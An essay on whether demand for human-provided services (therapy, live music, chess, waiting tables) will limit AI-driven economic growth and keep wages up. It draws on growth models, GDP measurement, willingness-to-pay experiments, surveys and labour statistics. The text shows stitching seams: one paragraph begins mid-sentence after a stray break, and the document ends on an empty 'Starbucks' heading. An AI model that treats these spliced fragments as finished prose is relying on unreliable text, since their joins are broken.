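In discussing human-validated services, Restrepo grants that a therapist's empathy may be impossible to copy, but assumes that enough compute can make up for it, because "quantity has a quality all its own". He imagines an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human. He also asks whether parents would keep sick children from a better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. In his equation, such services have a high but finite α.

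The examples suit his purpose because a patient mostly wants to get better. Sport is harder to fit in. Thompson and colleagues find it hard to imagine compute replacing athletes, because spectators value human struggle and achievement. For a buyer like that, α is infinite. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), which is about physical tasks, covers the same possibility and concludes that human labour persists even with unlimited compute if at least one essential task is infinitely expensive to automate.

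Whether an infinite α matters depends on σ, which measures how readily buyers accept other things instead. Suppose human performances have 20 per cent of spending, nobody can automate them and their number is fixed. If σ is 2 and output grows a hundredfold, performers earn ten times as much, while their share of spending falls to 2 per cent. Restrepo's prediction of a vanishing labour share still holds, but wages are not capped as he predicts. If σ is below 1, output as he defines it reaches a ceiling and performers end up with nearly all spending, so both predictions fail.

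Restrepo's classification of the arts as supplementary is therefore open to doubt. Informally, he calls work supplementary if people wouldn't regard a reduction in its supply as an absolute crisis, and few people would regard a shortage of concerts that way. His formal definition is stricter, because it requires the price to stay bounded however rich buyers become. Fans whose incomes keep rising might bid up the price of a concert seat without limit. Live music would then be a bottleneck by his definition, and no amount of compute would remove it.

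Even then, parts of the economy can keep growing. Thompson and colleagues observe that Restrepo's single output function combines two steps, the production of goods and services and the welfare that consumers get from them. A shortage of singers limits the second step. Trammell's equations separate the two, so power stations and laboratories can keep expanding after the fixed supply of performances has begun to limit consumers' welfare.

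### How official statistics average growth

GDP statistics don't separate the two cases either. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis calculates each year's growth twice, once at the previous year's prices and once at the current year's, according to its handbook *Estimating Methods* (2023). It takes the geometric mean of the two and multiplies the annual results together to get a long series. The result is close to an average of each sector's growth weighted by its share of spending.

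Suppose machine-made output grows by 30 per cent a year and human services don't grow at all. Total growth is 24 per cent if human services take 20 per cent of spending (0.8 × 30), but only 6 per cent if they take 80 per cent (0.2 × 30).

If σ is 0.5, the economy gets from the first situation to the second in less than eleven years:

| Year | Machine-made output | Human services' share of spending | Annual growth of total output | Total output |
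|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | 24% | 1 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 48% | 16% | 2.4 |
| 10 | 14 | 78% | 7% | 3.9 |
| 15 | 51 | 93% | 2% | 4.6 |
| 20 | 190 | 98% | 0.6% | 4.9 |

An economist who looked only at year 20 would see a stagnant economy, even though it made 190 times as many machine-made goods as it had twenty years earlier. Measured growth can slow after a transformation, partly because of that transformation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives American farming as a precedent. Huge productivity gains shrank farming's share of GDP to less than 1 per cent, and the paper argues that a large physical expansion could likewise occur regardless of how shares of GDP changed.

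Valuing everything at year-0 prices would remove the slowdown, and total output in year 20 would be 152 times its starting level instead of 4.9 times. But the US Bureau of Economic Analysis stopped using fixed base-year prices in 1996, partly because they overstate growth in the years after the base year. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, also rejects them, using the example of oceans turning into orange juice. At the old price of juice, this would count as an enormous economic boom, even though the only change was that juice had become free.

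Trammell's own example is closer to Baumol's. An economy produces only food, and its output grows by 5 per cent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, whose supply grows by 1 per cent a year. People have as much food as they would have had anyway, and music as well. But as food becomes plentiful, spending moves to quartets and measured growth falls towards 1 per cent. A ban on quartets would raise growth and make everyone worse off. Trammell gives about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply permanently limits GDP before its growth rate has risen more than tenfold. The candidates include the human touch, natural beaches, historical artefacts and aspects of governance.

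### Are people better off than the statistics suggest?

Coey concludes that the question of whether cost disease makes growth stagnate is mostly a distraction. He thinks economists should ask which sectors AI will change, how much, and how important those sectors are to people's lives. His model is Nordhaus's work on lighting. Lighting became vastly cheaper, which brought large welfare gains that mostly don't show up in GDP. On this view, costs rise in the slow sector because other sectors are becoming more productive, and a society that could afford lessons before can still afford them.

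That is true of a society as a whole, but individuals can lose, such as a pensioner who spends most of a fixed income on home care. Cost disease also can't rule out large changes, since it only occurs where some sector has changed a great deal.

The best answer to Coey is that welfare may still depend on what stays scarce. Buyers who won't substitute at all, like those in the example of tutors and shirtmakers, can become at most twice as well off. In the table, consumers in year 20 are 4.9 times as well off as at the start, and another doubling of machine-made goods would add about 1 per cent to that. Growth of 0.6 per cent then accurately reflects how little they would gain from further increases in machine production.

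GDP understates welfare in Coey's sense only if further conditions hold. Trammell shows that growth in real consumption tracks welfare exactly if everyone has the same tastes and those tastes are homothetic, meaning that people divide their budgets the same way however rich they are. The table assumes both conditions. Coey accepts the point in a footnote, saying that accumulated growth would reflect living standards if tastes were homothetic and statisticians measured quality and new goods correctly.

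Real tastes are not homothetic, but the resulting error doesn't always favour Coey's argument. In *Welfare and Output with Income Effects and Taste Shocks*, Baqaee and Burstein (2023) find that if rising incomes or changing tastes, rather than prices, caused the shift between sectors, cost disease matters twice as much for their preferred measure of welfare. This is because the statistics weight each fall in price by the good's share of spending at the time. A rich family that now mostly wants schooling and care benefits less from those past price falls than the statistics imply. So Coey is right that low growth wouldn't prove that AI had changed little, but his argument can't establish that people would be massively richer.

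### Which kinds of transformation the constraint affects

Economists define transformative AI in different ways. In the interview *Phil Trammell on economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell counts AI as transformative if it transforms economic growth, wages or the labour share. A strong preference for human services could hold back growth and keep the labour share from collapsing. In the table, growth starts at 24 per cent a year and drops below 1 per cent within twenty years, so whether it counts as transformative depends on how fast growth has to be and how long it has to last. Wages could still be transformed, since people would be supplying the one thing that had become scarce.

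Military power is much less exposed. A government buys air defence to stop missiles, and if its rivals build more missiles it will want more defence, regardless of how much its citizens spend on concerts and other human services. Most science is also much less exposed. A patient who takes a new drug, for example, rarely cares whether a person or a machine discovered it. Both fields may still need people, because drug trials require human volunteers and a country may insist that officers authorise every strike. These requirements limit production, and they would do so even if nobody preferred services provided by humans.

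Life expectancy is a mixed case because drugs, vaccines and clean water work whoever makes them, but treatment also depends on patients accepting it. If many people ignored medical advice unless it came from a human doctor, some of them would die earlier. Their preference would delay the use of new medicine, but researchers could still discover it.

For these reasons Trammell would use different measures for different questions. He suggests using energy consumption to track how quickly civilisation is using up its available resources, and a measure based on interest rates and the value people place on their own survival to track how well off they are. GDP growth might still be a fair guide to how fast the world seems to be changing, provided people's attention follows their spending. In the economy in the table, if energy use grew as fast as the output of machine-made goods, it would still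 be growing by 30 per cent a year in year 20, when GDP was growing by 0.6 per cent.

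## How much more will people pay for a human?

A preference for human services can hold back consumption only if it persists once good, cheap machine versions are available. Economists measure the preference by comparing people's willingness to pay, the most they would give, for a human version and a machine version. Asking people is unreliable because they don't have to spend the amount they name. Many experiments therefore have each participant name a maximum before a price is drawn at random. Anyone whose maximum is above the price buys at that price with real money. Participants do best to name their true maximum, because with a higher figure they might pay more than the item is worth to them, and with a lower one they might miss a bargain.

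### Having what others cannot have

People may want human work partly because there is only so much of it. Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, tested whether people value a thing more when others want it and can't get it. In their model, the most a person will pay is

b = v + α × E[max(w − v, 0)]

Here v is what the item is worth to the buyer for its own sake, and w is what it is worth to the excluded person who values it most. E denotes an expected value, because the buyer has to guess w. The constant α measures how much the buyer enjoys having what the other person lacks. Suppose a T-shirt is worth $4 to the buyer and $7 to someone excluded, and α is 0.9, which is roughly what Imas and Madarász estimate, with little confidence, from their first experiment. The buyer will pay up to $6.70.

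That experiment offered a specially designed T-shirt to 118 people in a university laboratory, each of whom had just earned 15 dollars. Everyone could bid in some sessions, while in others the experimenter first rolled a die to exclude between one and three people. The median bid was 2.50 dollars without exclusion and 5 dollars with it, though the average rose by only about half. In a later experiment, 100 people bid online for an art print. Their median bid was 4 dollars if everyone could buy and 6 dollars if only 60 people, chosen at random, could. Imas writes in *What will be scarce?*, an April 2026 essay, that willingness to pay roughly doubled in the first experiment and nearly doubled in the second. That is true of the median in the first, but the second claim overstates an increase of 50 per cent.

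Another experiment gives better evidence about the motive. Participants bid for a print knowing that one, two or three other people might lose the chance to buy it. When the others wanted the print at least as much as the bidder did, increasing their number from one to three raised the average bid of $3.67 by 68 cents. When the others wanted it less, bids didn't rise.

None of these experiments compared a person with a machine. People paid more for a T-shirt when others were excluded, but nobody mentioned who had made it. A newer experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel made the link to human work by having people bid for physical art prints that the researchers described as involving AI to different degrees. According to Imas, being the only copy instead of one of many added 44 per cent to the value of a human-made print and 21 per cent to the value of an AI-made one. Imas thinks the increase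 was smaller for AI-made prints because anything made with AI seems reproducible, however few copies exist.

The two percentages measure what exclusivity adds, not the human premium itself. If both kinds of print were worth 10 dollars when there were many copies, a single human-made copy would be worth 14.40 dollars and a single AI-made copy 12.10 dollars, so exclusivity alone would create a human premium of 19 per cent. Imas described the result more starkly in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that people valued a unique human-made print much more highly than a unique AI-made one, and that the existence of 500 copies sharply lowered the value of the human print but made no difference to the AI print. The accounts conflict on whether exclusivity adds 21 per cent or nothing to the value of AI-made work, but in both it adds much more to human work.

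### A market for computer games

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) set up a small market in which human designers competed with AI. In their first study, 296 Americans each redesigned three simple computer games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent. They had three rounds of instructions per game and played the current version between rounds. For the competing games, an AI gave the same agent a single instruction and never tested the result. Participants then acted as customers and stated how much they would pay, up to a dollar, to play a redesigned game for at least a minute instead of the plain original.

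On average, customers would pay 47 cents for an AI-designed game and 37 cents for a human-designed one. The researchers then hired 180 creative professionals, including game developers and graphic designers, and recruited 549 new customers. The professionals did better than the amateurs but still did worse than the AI. They had expected their own games to sell for 17 cents more.

To look for a human premium, Conlon and Schwardmann told some customers whether a human or an AI had designed each game and left others to guess, but the guessers couldn't tell the difference. Across the studies, the AI's advantage was 6.8 cents among customers who didn't know the designer and 6.0 cents among those who did. The informed customers had noticed the information, since they later remembered the designer correctly for 93 per cent of games. Telling them that their money would go to the human designer made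 no difference either.

The published statistics imply a margin of error of about 6 cents either way, so the experiment can't rule out a human premium of up to about 7 cents, nearly a fifth of what people would pay for a human-designed game. An AI wrote the code for every game, so customers were choosing only between AI directed by a person and AI alone, and they never met the designer. Conlon and Schwardmann think the result applies to ordinary creative jobs, but they are less sure about music and books, where a few stars dominate the market.

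### Labels and blind comparisons

In late 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten showed its readers 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-made, and asked which ones a person had made. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed the answers of 11,123 people. The median reader got 60 per cent right, when guessing would give 50. The two pictures most often named as favourites were both AI-made. Even among readers with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47 per cent chose an AI-made favourite, slightly below the 52 per cent expected from random choice.

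Readers judged their favourite picture to be human-made 77 per cent of the time, while other readers judged the same pictures to be human-made 55 per cent of the time. People may enjoy a picture more once they believe a person made it, or they may be moved by it and conclude that a person must have made it. Chen and colleagues can't separate the two explanations with these data, but under either one, hidden AI work can earn the esteem that people mean to give to human work. A seller who wants to charge extra for human work therefore needs some way to prove its origin.

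When people do know that AI made a work, they usually rate it lower. Chen and colleagues review experiments in which people found the same painting less beautiful, profound and valuable when it was labeled as AI-made rather than human-made, and others with similar results for music and news headlines. ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026) describes research in which consumers lost their preference for AI music once they learned its origin.

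People may rate creative work lower when they think an AI made it, yet spend just as much on it. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 people the start of a short story that ChatGPT had written in the style of the novelist Jason Brown, labelled as the work of either a human or an AI. Readers who saw the AI label rated the story significantly lower. But they spent as long reading it, and would give up as much money and do as much work to finish it, as readers who thought a person had written it. By contrast, in *Struggle Premium* (2026), a survey with no money at stake, 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work. Such surveys probably overstate what people would pay.

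In the experiments with real money, people paid a human premium for art prints but not for stories or games. This may be because a print is an object to own and show to visitors, while the story and the games were a few minutes' entertainment. Three experiments with different designs are too few to draw a confident conclusion.

Researchers also disagree about whether people reward human work or penalise machine work. In Zhang and Gosline's study of persuasive writing, *Human Favoritism, Not AI Aversion*, knowing the source made people think better of human content but no worse of AI content, according to MIT Sloan's summary. In experiments that Columbia Business School describes, people valued human-labelled art more highly only when they saw it beside AI-labelled art. If that holds elsewhere, the spread of AI could create a premium for human work by giving people something to compare it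 with.

### Which services would people refuse to hand over?

Art is a small part of the economy, and care, teaching and medicine are much larger. The evidence for those services comes mostly from surveys. *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, summarises a 2025 survey of 2,357 American adults by the school's Simon Friis and James Riley. Each person rated about ten of 940 occupations twice, once for AI as it was then and once for an imagined AI that did the job better than people and at lower cost. The public supported automating 30 per cent of occupations in the first case and 58 per cent in the second.

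For a small group of jobs, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, people rejected AI however good and cheap it was. Friis and Riley attribute this to moral repugnance, the feeling that using AI for something is wrong whatever the benefits. But 42 per cent of occupations still lacked support in the second case, far more than this small group. Some respondents may have had weaker moral objections, worried about unemployment, or not believed in the imagined AI. The study collected 23,570 ratings, according to the abstract reproduced in the blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026). That is only about 25 for each occupation, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the result for any one job.

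These are opinions about what society should do, and they don't translate directly into purchases. For example, someone who never goes to church may still object strongly to a robot priest.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 289 American adults who had used AI before, conducted between April and July 2026. Each person considered nine tasks from a list of 45 and said how much of each they would want an AI to do in their own life if it could do the whole task. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it), the average was 2.4 for travel and 1.5 for mental health and emotional support. For mental health, 32 per cent wanted the AI to do none of it and 10 per cent wanted it to do all of it.

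Reluctance to use AI doesn't always create work for a person, because people can also do things themselves. Someone who won't let an AI write a diary entry won't hire a person to write it either. People who worried that automation would make their lives less fulfilling wanted less of it, which suggests that some of the reluctance came from wanting to do the task themselves. Wheeler and colleagues asked what people would pay, but only for an AI version. The median respondent would pay 10 dollars once for an AI to do a typical task and 5 dollars for emotional support, for which 44 per cent would pay nothing. They might have paid a great deal for a human therapist, or they might have talked to a friend instead.

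### Five reasons to prefer a person

Buyers may prefer a person because they expect better work, because they trust people and can hold them responsible, because they want someone's attention, because human work is exclusive, or because they think using a machine is wrong. Better AI would weaken some of these reasons more than others.

Of the reasons to pay more for a human, the expectation of better work should fade most as AI improves, although people may take time to notice the improvement. Friis and Riley's respondents supported automating nearly twice as many occupations when they imagined a better machine. The professional game designers were wrong about who would win, but they changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea for a game.

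Trust depends partly on competence, so a good record should increase trust in AI. On average, Wheeler's respondents rated their trust in human workers at 3.4 out of 5 and in AI agents at 3.0, with AI falling to 2.5 for emotional support. Those who trusted AI more also wanted it to do more. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) cites a field experiment by Yang and colleagues in which clients relied more on a service, and got more value from it, when a human specialist worked alongside the AI. That advantage would shrink if the specialist no longer caught any of the AI's mistakes. Accountability depends less on competence. However capable AI becomes, a patient can still sue a doctor, and a medical board can still take away the doctor's licence. But many patients might be satisfied if the AI company had to pay for the AI's errors.

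The desire for attention may be harder to satisfy with a machine. If clients want to feel understood, an AI that listens well and remembers everything may be enough, and studies of AI companions offer some evidence of how often it is. If they want another person to have spent time on them, no improvement in AI will help. *Human Favoritism, Not AI Aversion* cites an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which people thought worse of someone they believed had used AI to write them a consoling email. Humans had written all the emails, so the wording can't explain the reaction. However, a friend gives that time freely, and it is unclear how much of its value remains when a therapist charges by the hour.

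Imas expects the desire for exclusivity to last because people can still want what others lack, however rich they become. Human work is also limited, because each person has only so many hours to sell. Better AI might even strengthen the desire by making everything else easier to copy. But exclusivity doesn't require a human. It raised the value of the T-shirts and, in Imas's written account, of the AI-made prints. Sellers can produce a machine-made design once and delete the file, and rich buyers can compete for beachfront land. Most people also can't enjoy exclusivity in the same good at the same time, because it requires that some go without.

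Moral objections, as Friis and Riley define them, don't depend on how well the AI works. But they may fade if people get used to a practice or the practice changes. In an experiment reported by Scientific American, people found AI images less morally acceptable after learning that the system had trained on a large collection of artists' work. If they objected because nobody had paid the artists, licence fees might satisfy them. Moral objections can also affect the economy even if nobody pays more for a human. For example, voters who think AI childcare is wrong can ban it, even for parents who would happily use it.

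The reasons to pay more for a human that depend least on AI's abilities are therefore attention, exclusivity and moral objection. Of these, experiments with real money have tested only exclusivity with any directness. The evidence on attention and moral objection, which matter most in care, consists of opinions and ratings.

### From a premium to a share of spending

Even an accurate estimate of the premium wouldn't show how many people would choose the human service, because that also depends on prices. Suppose a parent values an hour with a machine tutor at 40 dollars and an hour with a human tutor at 60 dollars, a premium of 20 dollars, or 50 per cent. The machine costs 1 dollar an hour and the human costs 50. The parent gains 39 dollars from the machine (40 − 1) and only 10 dollars from the human (60 − 50), and so chooses the machine. The parent would choose the human only if the premium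 were more than 49 dollars, the difference in price.

In most of the experiments, the human and machine versions had the same range of possible prices, so participants never faced a choice like this. As AI gets cheaper and wages rise, the price gap will widen, and human providers will keep the same customers only if the premium those customers will pay, in dollars, grows too. It may well grow, since richer people can afford to pay more for what they like, but an experiment at today's incomes can't show how quickly.

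Economists also can't work out the share of spending from the number of customers alone. If 10 families in 100 pay 50 dollars for a lesson from a human and the other 90 pay 1 dollar for a lesson from a machine, human tutors teach a tenth of the lessons but receive 85 per cent of the money spent on tutoring. Tutoring might still be a tiny part of the economy, so to find the share of total spending that goes to human services, economists would also need to know how much families spend on everything else.

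### Which parts of a job need a person?

Most services combine many tasks, and a buyer may want a person for only a few of them. The art experiments show that a lot can depend on how a human and an AI divide the work. Columbia Business School reports that people valued art made by a human and an AI together less than art by a human alone, but more than art by an AI alone. *Personalizing AI art boosts credit, not beauty* (2026) found that people gave more credit to someone who used personalised AI to make an image, but did not appreciate the image more. In Conlon and Schwardmann's market, having a human in charge of the AI did not detectably raise the price.

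Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, told Patel that economists lack the data to say which jobs are relational. A doctor, for example, talks to patients but also fills in insurance forms and calls pharmaceutical companies. If patients would pay more for a human doctor to deliver the diagnosis and offer support, Imas would call the job relational even if machines did everything else. To find out, researchers would have to measure how much people would pay for a person to do each task in the job.

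Imas proposes conjoint analysis, in which people choose between versions of a product that differ in price and several features, and researchers infer from their choices what each feature is worth. Suppose patients value a fully automated consultation at 60 dollars, one in which a doctor spends ten minutes explaining the diagnosis at 100 dollars, and one in which the doctor also fills in the forms at 100 dollars. The ten-minute conversation then accounts for the whole 40-dollar premium. If a doctor's time costs 200 dollars an hour, the conversation costs about 33 dollars and patients will buy it, but a full hour would cost far more than the premium. The job would survive, but each patient would need much less of a doctor's time, so total employment would depend on how many more consultations people wanted.

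Repeating the choices at different prices would show how quickly patients give up the conversation as doctors become more expensive. That would provide the missing estimate of σ between human and machine versions of a service.

Existing surveys only partly answer this question. Shao and colleagues, in *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), collected opinions on automating 844 tasks from the workers who do them, but not from customers. Wheeler and colleagues surveyed customers but didn't ask how much more they would pay for a human. Friis and Riley asked about whole occupations, so respondents couldn't say, for example, that they wanted a human therapist to listen but didn't care whether a human kept the notes.

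Patel pointed out that many of the things AI might produce, such as new drugs that keep people healthier, don't exist yet. Even complete data on today's services couldn't show how much people would spend on those products instead of on a human doctor's time. Imas agreed. If machines keep producing new things that people want, human services could make up a small share of spending even if the human premium stays large.

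## What happened to performers and waiters once machines could replace them?

Experiments on the human premium last a few minutes and involve small sums. Occupations that have competed with machines for decades offer different evidence, because buyers have repeatedly made real choices between people and machines. In the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, the economist Adam Ozimek argues from such cases that customers' desire for "the human touch" has kept people in many jobs that machines could have taken over long ago.

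Ozimek's main example is the piano. Edwin Votey invented the player piano in 1895. It read music from holes in a roll of paper and used air pressure to press the keys, so a person only had to pump the pedals. Player pianos have almost disappeared, while hotels and bars still hire pianists. But bars without a pianist usually play recordings, which Ozimek acknowledges have been the more serious competitor. Thomas Edison invented the phonograph in 1877, and a commercial version went on sale in the 1890s.

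### The cinema musicians

Silent films created thousands of jobs for musicians, because cinemas hired pianists, organists and whole orchestras to accompany them. Films with recorded sound then eliminated many of those jobs. *The Jazz Singer*, the first full-length film with synchronised singing and spoken dialogue, opened in 1927. *The Birth of the Talkies*, a history of early sound film, quotes a government estimate that 9,885 of the roughly 20,000 musicians in American cinemas lost their jobs within two years. In New York, the number of cinema musicians fell from 3,200 in 1928 to 1,500 in 1931. The Depression made it harder for them to find other work, but it doesn't explain why cinemas let them go, since in July 1929, before the crash, cinemas were doing 30 per cent more business than the year before.

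The musicians' union spent hundreds of thousands of dollars campaigning against "canned music", and its president assured members that the industry would return to "the human element" within a year or so. In San Francisco, the union sued unsuccessfully to stop cinemas from using sound equipment unless they also employed musicians. The public did not side with the musicians, according to Kelley (2010) in *Music History*.

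Other people gained from the change to sound film. Studios needed songs, and George and Ira Gershwin signed a $100,000 contract to write for their first sound film. Sound projectors needed two licensed operators, while silent ones had needed a man and a boy, and membership of the stagehands' and projectionists' union rose from 24,342 in 1926 to about 32,000 in 1931. Hardly any of this helped the pianists, because they were not trained as projectionists and most did not write hit songs.

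Cinema audiences paid to see a film, and live music was the only good way to accompany one. Once recorded soundtracks could replace the orchestra, few of them paid extra for live music. People who go out specifically to hear a band are a better test of the human premium.

### Are there more musicians than ever?

Ozimek counts more than 200,000 musicians and composers in the United States, the most since his data begin in 1850. A reader replied that since 1900 the population had grown more than four and a half times and the number of musicians only two and a half times, which leaves about half as many musicians per person as in 1900.

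Official figures broadly support both of them. For 1900, the table uses the Census Bureau's *Report on Occupations*; for the next three censuses, its *Comparative Occupation and Industry Statistics, 1930 and 1940*; and for 2023, the National Endowment for the Arts' *Artists and Other Cultural Workers* (2025). The totals for all workers up to 1930 come from the Census Bureau's *Comparative Occupation Statistics, 1870-1930*.

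| Year | Musicians | Per 1,000 workers | Per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 92,174 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 1910 | 139,112 | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| 1920 | 130,165 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| 1930 | 165,044 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| 2023 | 230,000 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

The early figures include music teachers, but the 2023 figure does not. Removing the teachers would only lower the early numbers, which makes Ozimek's record safer but the reader's claim less certain. If a little over two fifths of the people counted in 1900 mainly taught, the number of performers per head has not fallen. Their share of the workforce has held steady only if nearly three fifths mainly taught. So the share of workers who perform for a living has probably fallen, but perhaps by much less than the table suggests.

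The table also obscures the severe job losses among cinema musicians. The number of musicians rose between 1920 and 1930 partly because the Census Bureau then recorded people's usual occupation, so it still counted a pianist who had just lost a job as a pianist.

It is also unclear whether the number is still growing. The National Endowment for the Arts gives 225,000 for 2019, about the same as in 2023. Its figures count people by their main job and include those looking for work. The Labor Department instead counts jobs, and Guitar World's *Nearly 1 In 1,000 Americans Is a Working Musician* reported its 2010 figure for musicians and singers as 176,200. The department's Bureau of Labor Statistics gave 187,600 for 2018, and the latest edition of its *Musicians and Singers* gives 169,800 for 2024.

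Recordings have not destroyed the occupation, since there are now a record number of musicians, but the number per person has fallen since 1900. These figures don't measure musicians' hours or earnings, and part-time work is common.

The surviving jobs also differ somewhat from those in Ozimek's bar bands. Religious, civic and similar organisations provide 35 per cent of musicians' jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, while performing arts companies, spectator sports and related businesses provide 14 per cent. Most of the remaining musicians are self-employed. A congregation may well want people to lead its singing however good recordings become. But the Bureau expects only 1 per cent growth in musicians' jobs by 2034, partly because it expects fewer people to take part in church activities.

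Ozimek thinks the human touch is a normal good, meaning that people buy more of it as they get richer. One of his readers asked how live music could be a normal good if Americans had become many times richer and bought less of it per head. Another answered that richer people do buy more live music at any given moment, but new technology has repeatedly reduced everyone's demand for it. This reader compared live music to horses, which were a normal good in 1880 and still are, though there are far fewer of them now. The first reader replied that this was the problem, since AI is also a new technology that might replace what people used to buy. A high income elasticity therefore protects an occupation only as long as nothing cheaper comes along that customers like nearly as much.

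### The arts' share of the economy

Trammell puts arts, entertainment and recreation at 1.1 per cent of American GDP, slightly less than mining, and the sector's wages at under 0.6 per cent. Performers receive only part of those wages, because the sector also includes casinos, gyms and amusement parks. The wage figure also leaves out some performers, such as church organists, whose pay counts towards a different sector.

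If all 169,800 musicians' jobs were full-time and paid the median wage of $42.45 an hour, their wages would total about $14 billion a year, or 0.05 per cent of GDP. Many of the jobs are part-time, which lowers the true figure, while the earnings of stars raise it. Even several times that amount would be a tiny part of the economy.

Talkies threatened live theatre as well as cinema musicians. In June 1929, twenty of the twenty-two managers at a convention of American stock companies, which staged plays outside the big commercial theatres, complained that talkies were destroying their business. As Trammell notes, people now spend much more in total on films than on live theatre, although a theatre ticket often costs more. Films still employ human actors, but one cast can serve every cinema in the world, while a play needs its actors on stage for every performance.

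Spending on music is a poor guide to how far recordings have replaced performers. Suppose a listener pays 12 dollars a month for a streaming service and goes to two concerts a year at 72 dollars each. Because recordings are so cheap, live music gets half of what the listener spends on music but only about five hours of what may be several hundred hours of listening. Human services could keep a large share of spending in the same way in a world full of machines.

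### Superstars

In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen explained how small differences in talent can lead to very large differences in earnings. This happens when customers find several mediocre performances a poor substitute for a single excellent one, and when a performer can reach more customers at little extra cost.

In a simple example, 100 towns each have one singer and 1,000 listeners who spend a dollar a week on music. Every singer earns 1,000 dollars a week. Then records arrive, and listeners everywhere spend half their music money on records by the best singer, who is only slightly better than the others. Ignoring the cost of making the records, that singer now earns 50,500 dollars a week and each of the others earns 500. People spend as much on singers as before, and there are still 100 singers, but one of them earns about a hundred times as much as any other.

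Stars reach fewer people by touring than by recording, because a band can only play in one city each night. But amplifiers let it fill a stadium, and it already has fans in every city on the route because of its recordings. So listeners who insist on seeing a human perform in person may still all choose the same few performers. Taylor Swift can fill arenas around the world at very high prices. Ozimek is right that bad bar bands also find work, but they earn much less.

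Musicians' wages are unusually unequal. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and 1 when one person earns everything. Data USA's *Musicians and singers* gives 0.608 for musicians' wages in 2024, against 0.474 for all workers. Part-time work accounts for some of the difference, but nobody can say how much recordings contributed without comparable figures from before the phonograph.

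Trammell points out that a few top entertainers could keep the labour share above zero while everyone else's wages dwindled as a fraction of GDP. A strong human premium would then make some people extremely rich and do very little for the typical worker.

### Chess

Computers have been able to beat the best human chess players since the 1990s, but according to Trammell, people spend more in total to watch humans play than to watch programs play each other. In the Economic Innovation Group's podcast episode *AI and the Human Touch* (2026), presenter Cardiff Garcia observes that audiences want machines kept out of the game altogether, and that an accusation of secret computer help can become a scandal.

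Chess is one of the purest examples of a service valued for being human. Spectators pay to see what a person can do, so better software can't win them over and, in Restrepo's terms, no amount of compute can replace the player.

Yet hardly anyone makes a living from playing chess. Prize money goes mostly to a small group at the top, and other professionals depend on coaching, writing or streaming. Rosen's theory explains why. One game between two leading players can entertain any number of viewers, so the audience can grow without more players. Demand for human service creates many jobs only where each customer takes up much of a worker's day, as a care home patient does.

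### Waiters and tablets

Restaurants employ far more people than concert halls. In 2013 the American chain Chili's introduced tablets at 125 of its restaurants so that customers could order and pay without a waiter. Thousands of restaurants now have them, and many others let customers order on their phones. Ozimek writes that on paper the waiter's job "has been fully automated for over a decade". But the United States still has 1.9 million waiters, who hold 2.3 million waiting jobs because some have two.

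The number of jobs for waiters has fallen, though. *Job Outlook for Waiters and Waitresses*, which reproduces government data, gives 2,600,500 jobs in 2016 and a forecast of 7 per cent growth over the following decade. But by 2025 the number had dropped 12 per cent, to 2,284,400, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Waiters and Waitresses*.

Tablets don't explain all of this, because the pandemic came in between. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had forecast 2.71 million jobs in 2029. Its *Waiters and waitresses, projected employment levels in target year* lowers that to 2.28 million if the pandemic had a strong impact, which is almost exactly the number in 2025. The Bureau now expects jobs to grow 2 per cent by 2035, so it doesn't foresee tablets causing mass job losses among waiters.

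Over a longer period, employment has held up much better for waiters than for musicians. The Census Bureau counted 107,430 waiters in 1900, and their number has since grown about eighteenfold, or fourfold relative to the population. Some of that growth probably replaced work that servants used to do at home, since the same census counted 1.46 million servants. Still, employment in this labour-intensive service grew much faster than the population as the country got richer.

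Restaurants with tablets may keep waiters because a tablet does only part of their job, rather than because diners want a human. The tablet takes the order and the payment, but someone still has to carry hot plates through a crowded room, clear the table, find a high chair and deal with the customer whose steak is raw. One of Ozimek's readers made this objection, and a forecaster quoted in Metaculus' *Restaurant Servers* also attributes the job's survival to the need for physical presence in crowded, unpredictable places. If that is the main reason, good enough robots would replace waiters, just as they would replace roofers.

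Ozimek's best reply is the example of the Olive Garden chain, where customers can order and pay by tablet but a waiter still greets them, offers to take the order and checks on them during the meal. He sees this as a strong signal that the waiter adds something a tablet doesn't. I think the signal is fairly weak.

because the restaurant has to employ someone to bring the food anyway, and a greeting adds little to the cost. Tips also weaken the owner's reason to cut staff, since customers pay much of an American waiter's income directly.

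Expensive restaurants are better evidence that customers value being served by people. They use tablets less, and they employ people to pull out chairs, advise on wine and clear crumbs between courses. Ozimek once ate at a restaurant where two men did nothing but open the front door and greet customers by name. An automatic door would have been much cheaper, so the diners were evidently paying for the men. But few meals include such service. Cafeterias and fast-food counters dropped table service long before tablets, and customers accepted this in return for lower prices. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Food and Beverage Serving and Related Workers* counts 5.03 million jobs in a separate group of food-service occupations and expects them to grow by 5 per cent between 2024 and 2034. Restaurants can evidently drop much of the personal attention and still need many workers.

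### Starbucks

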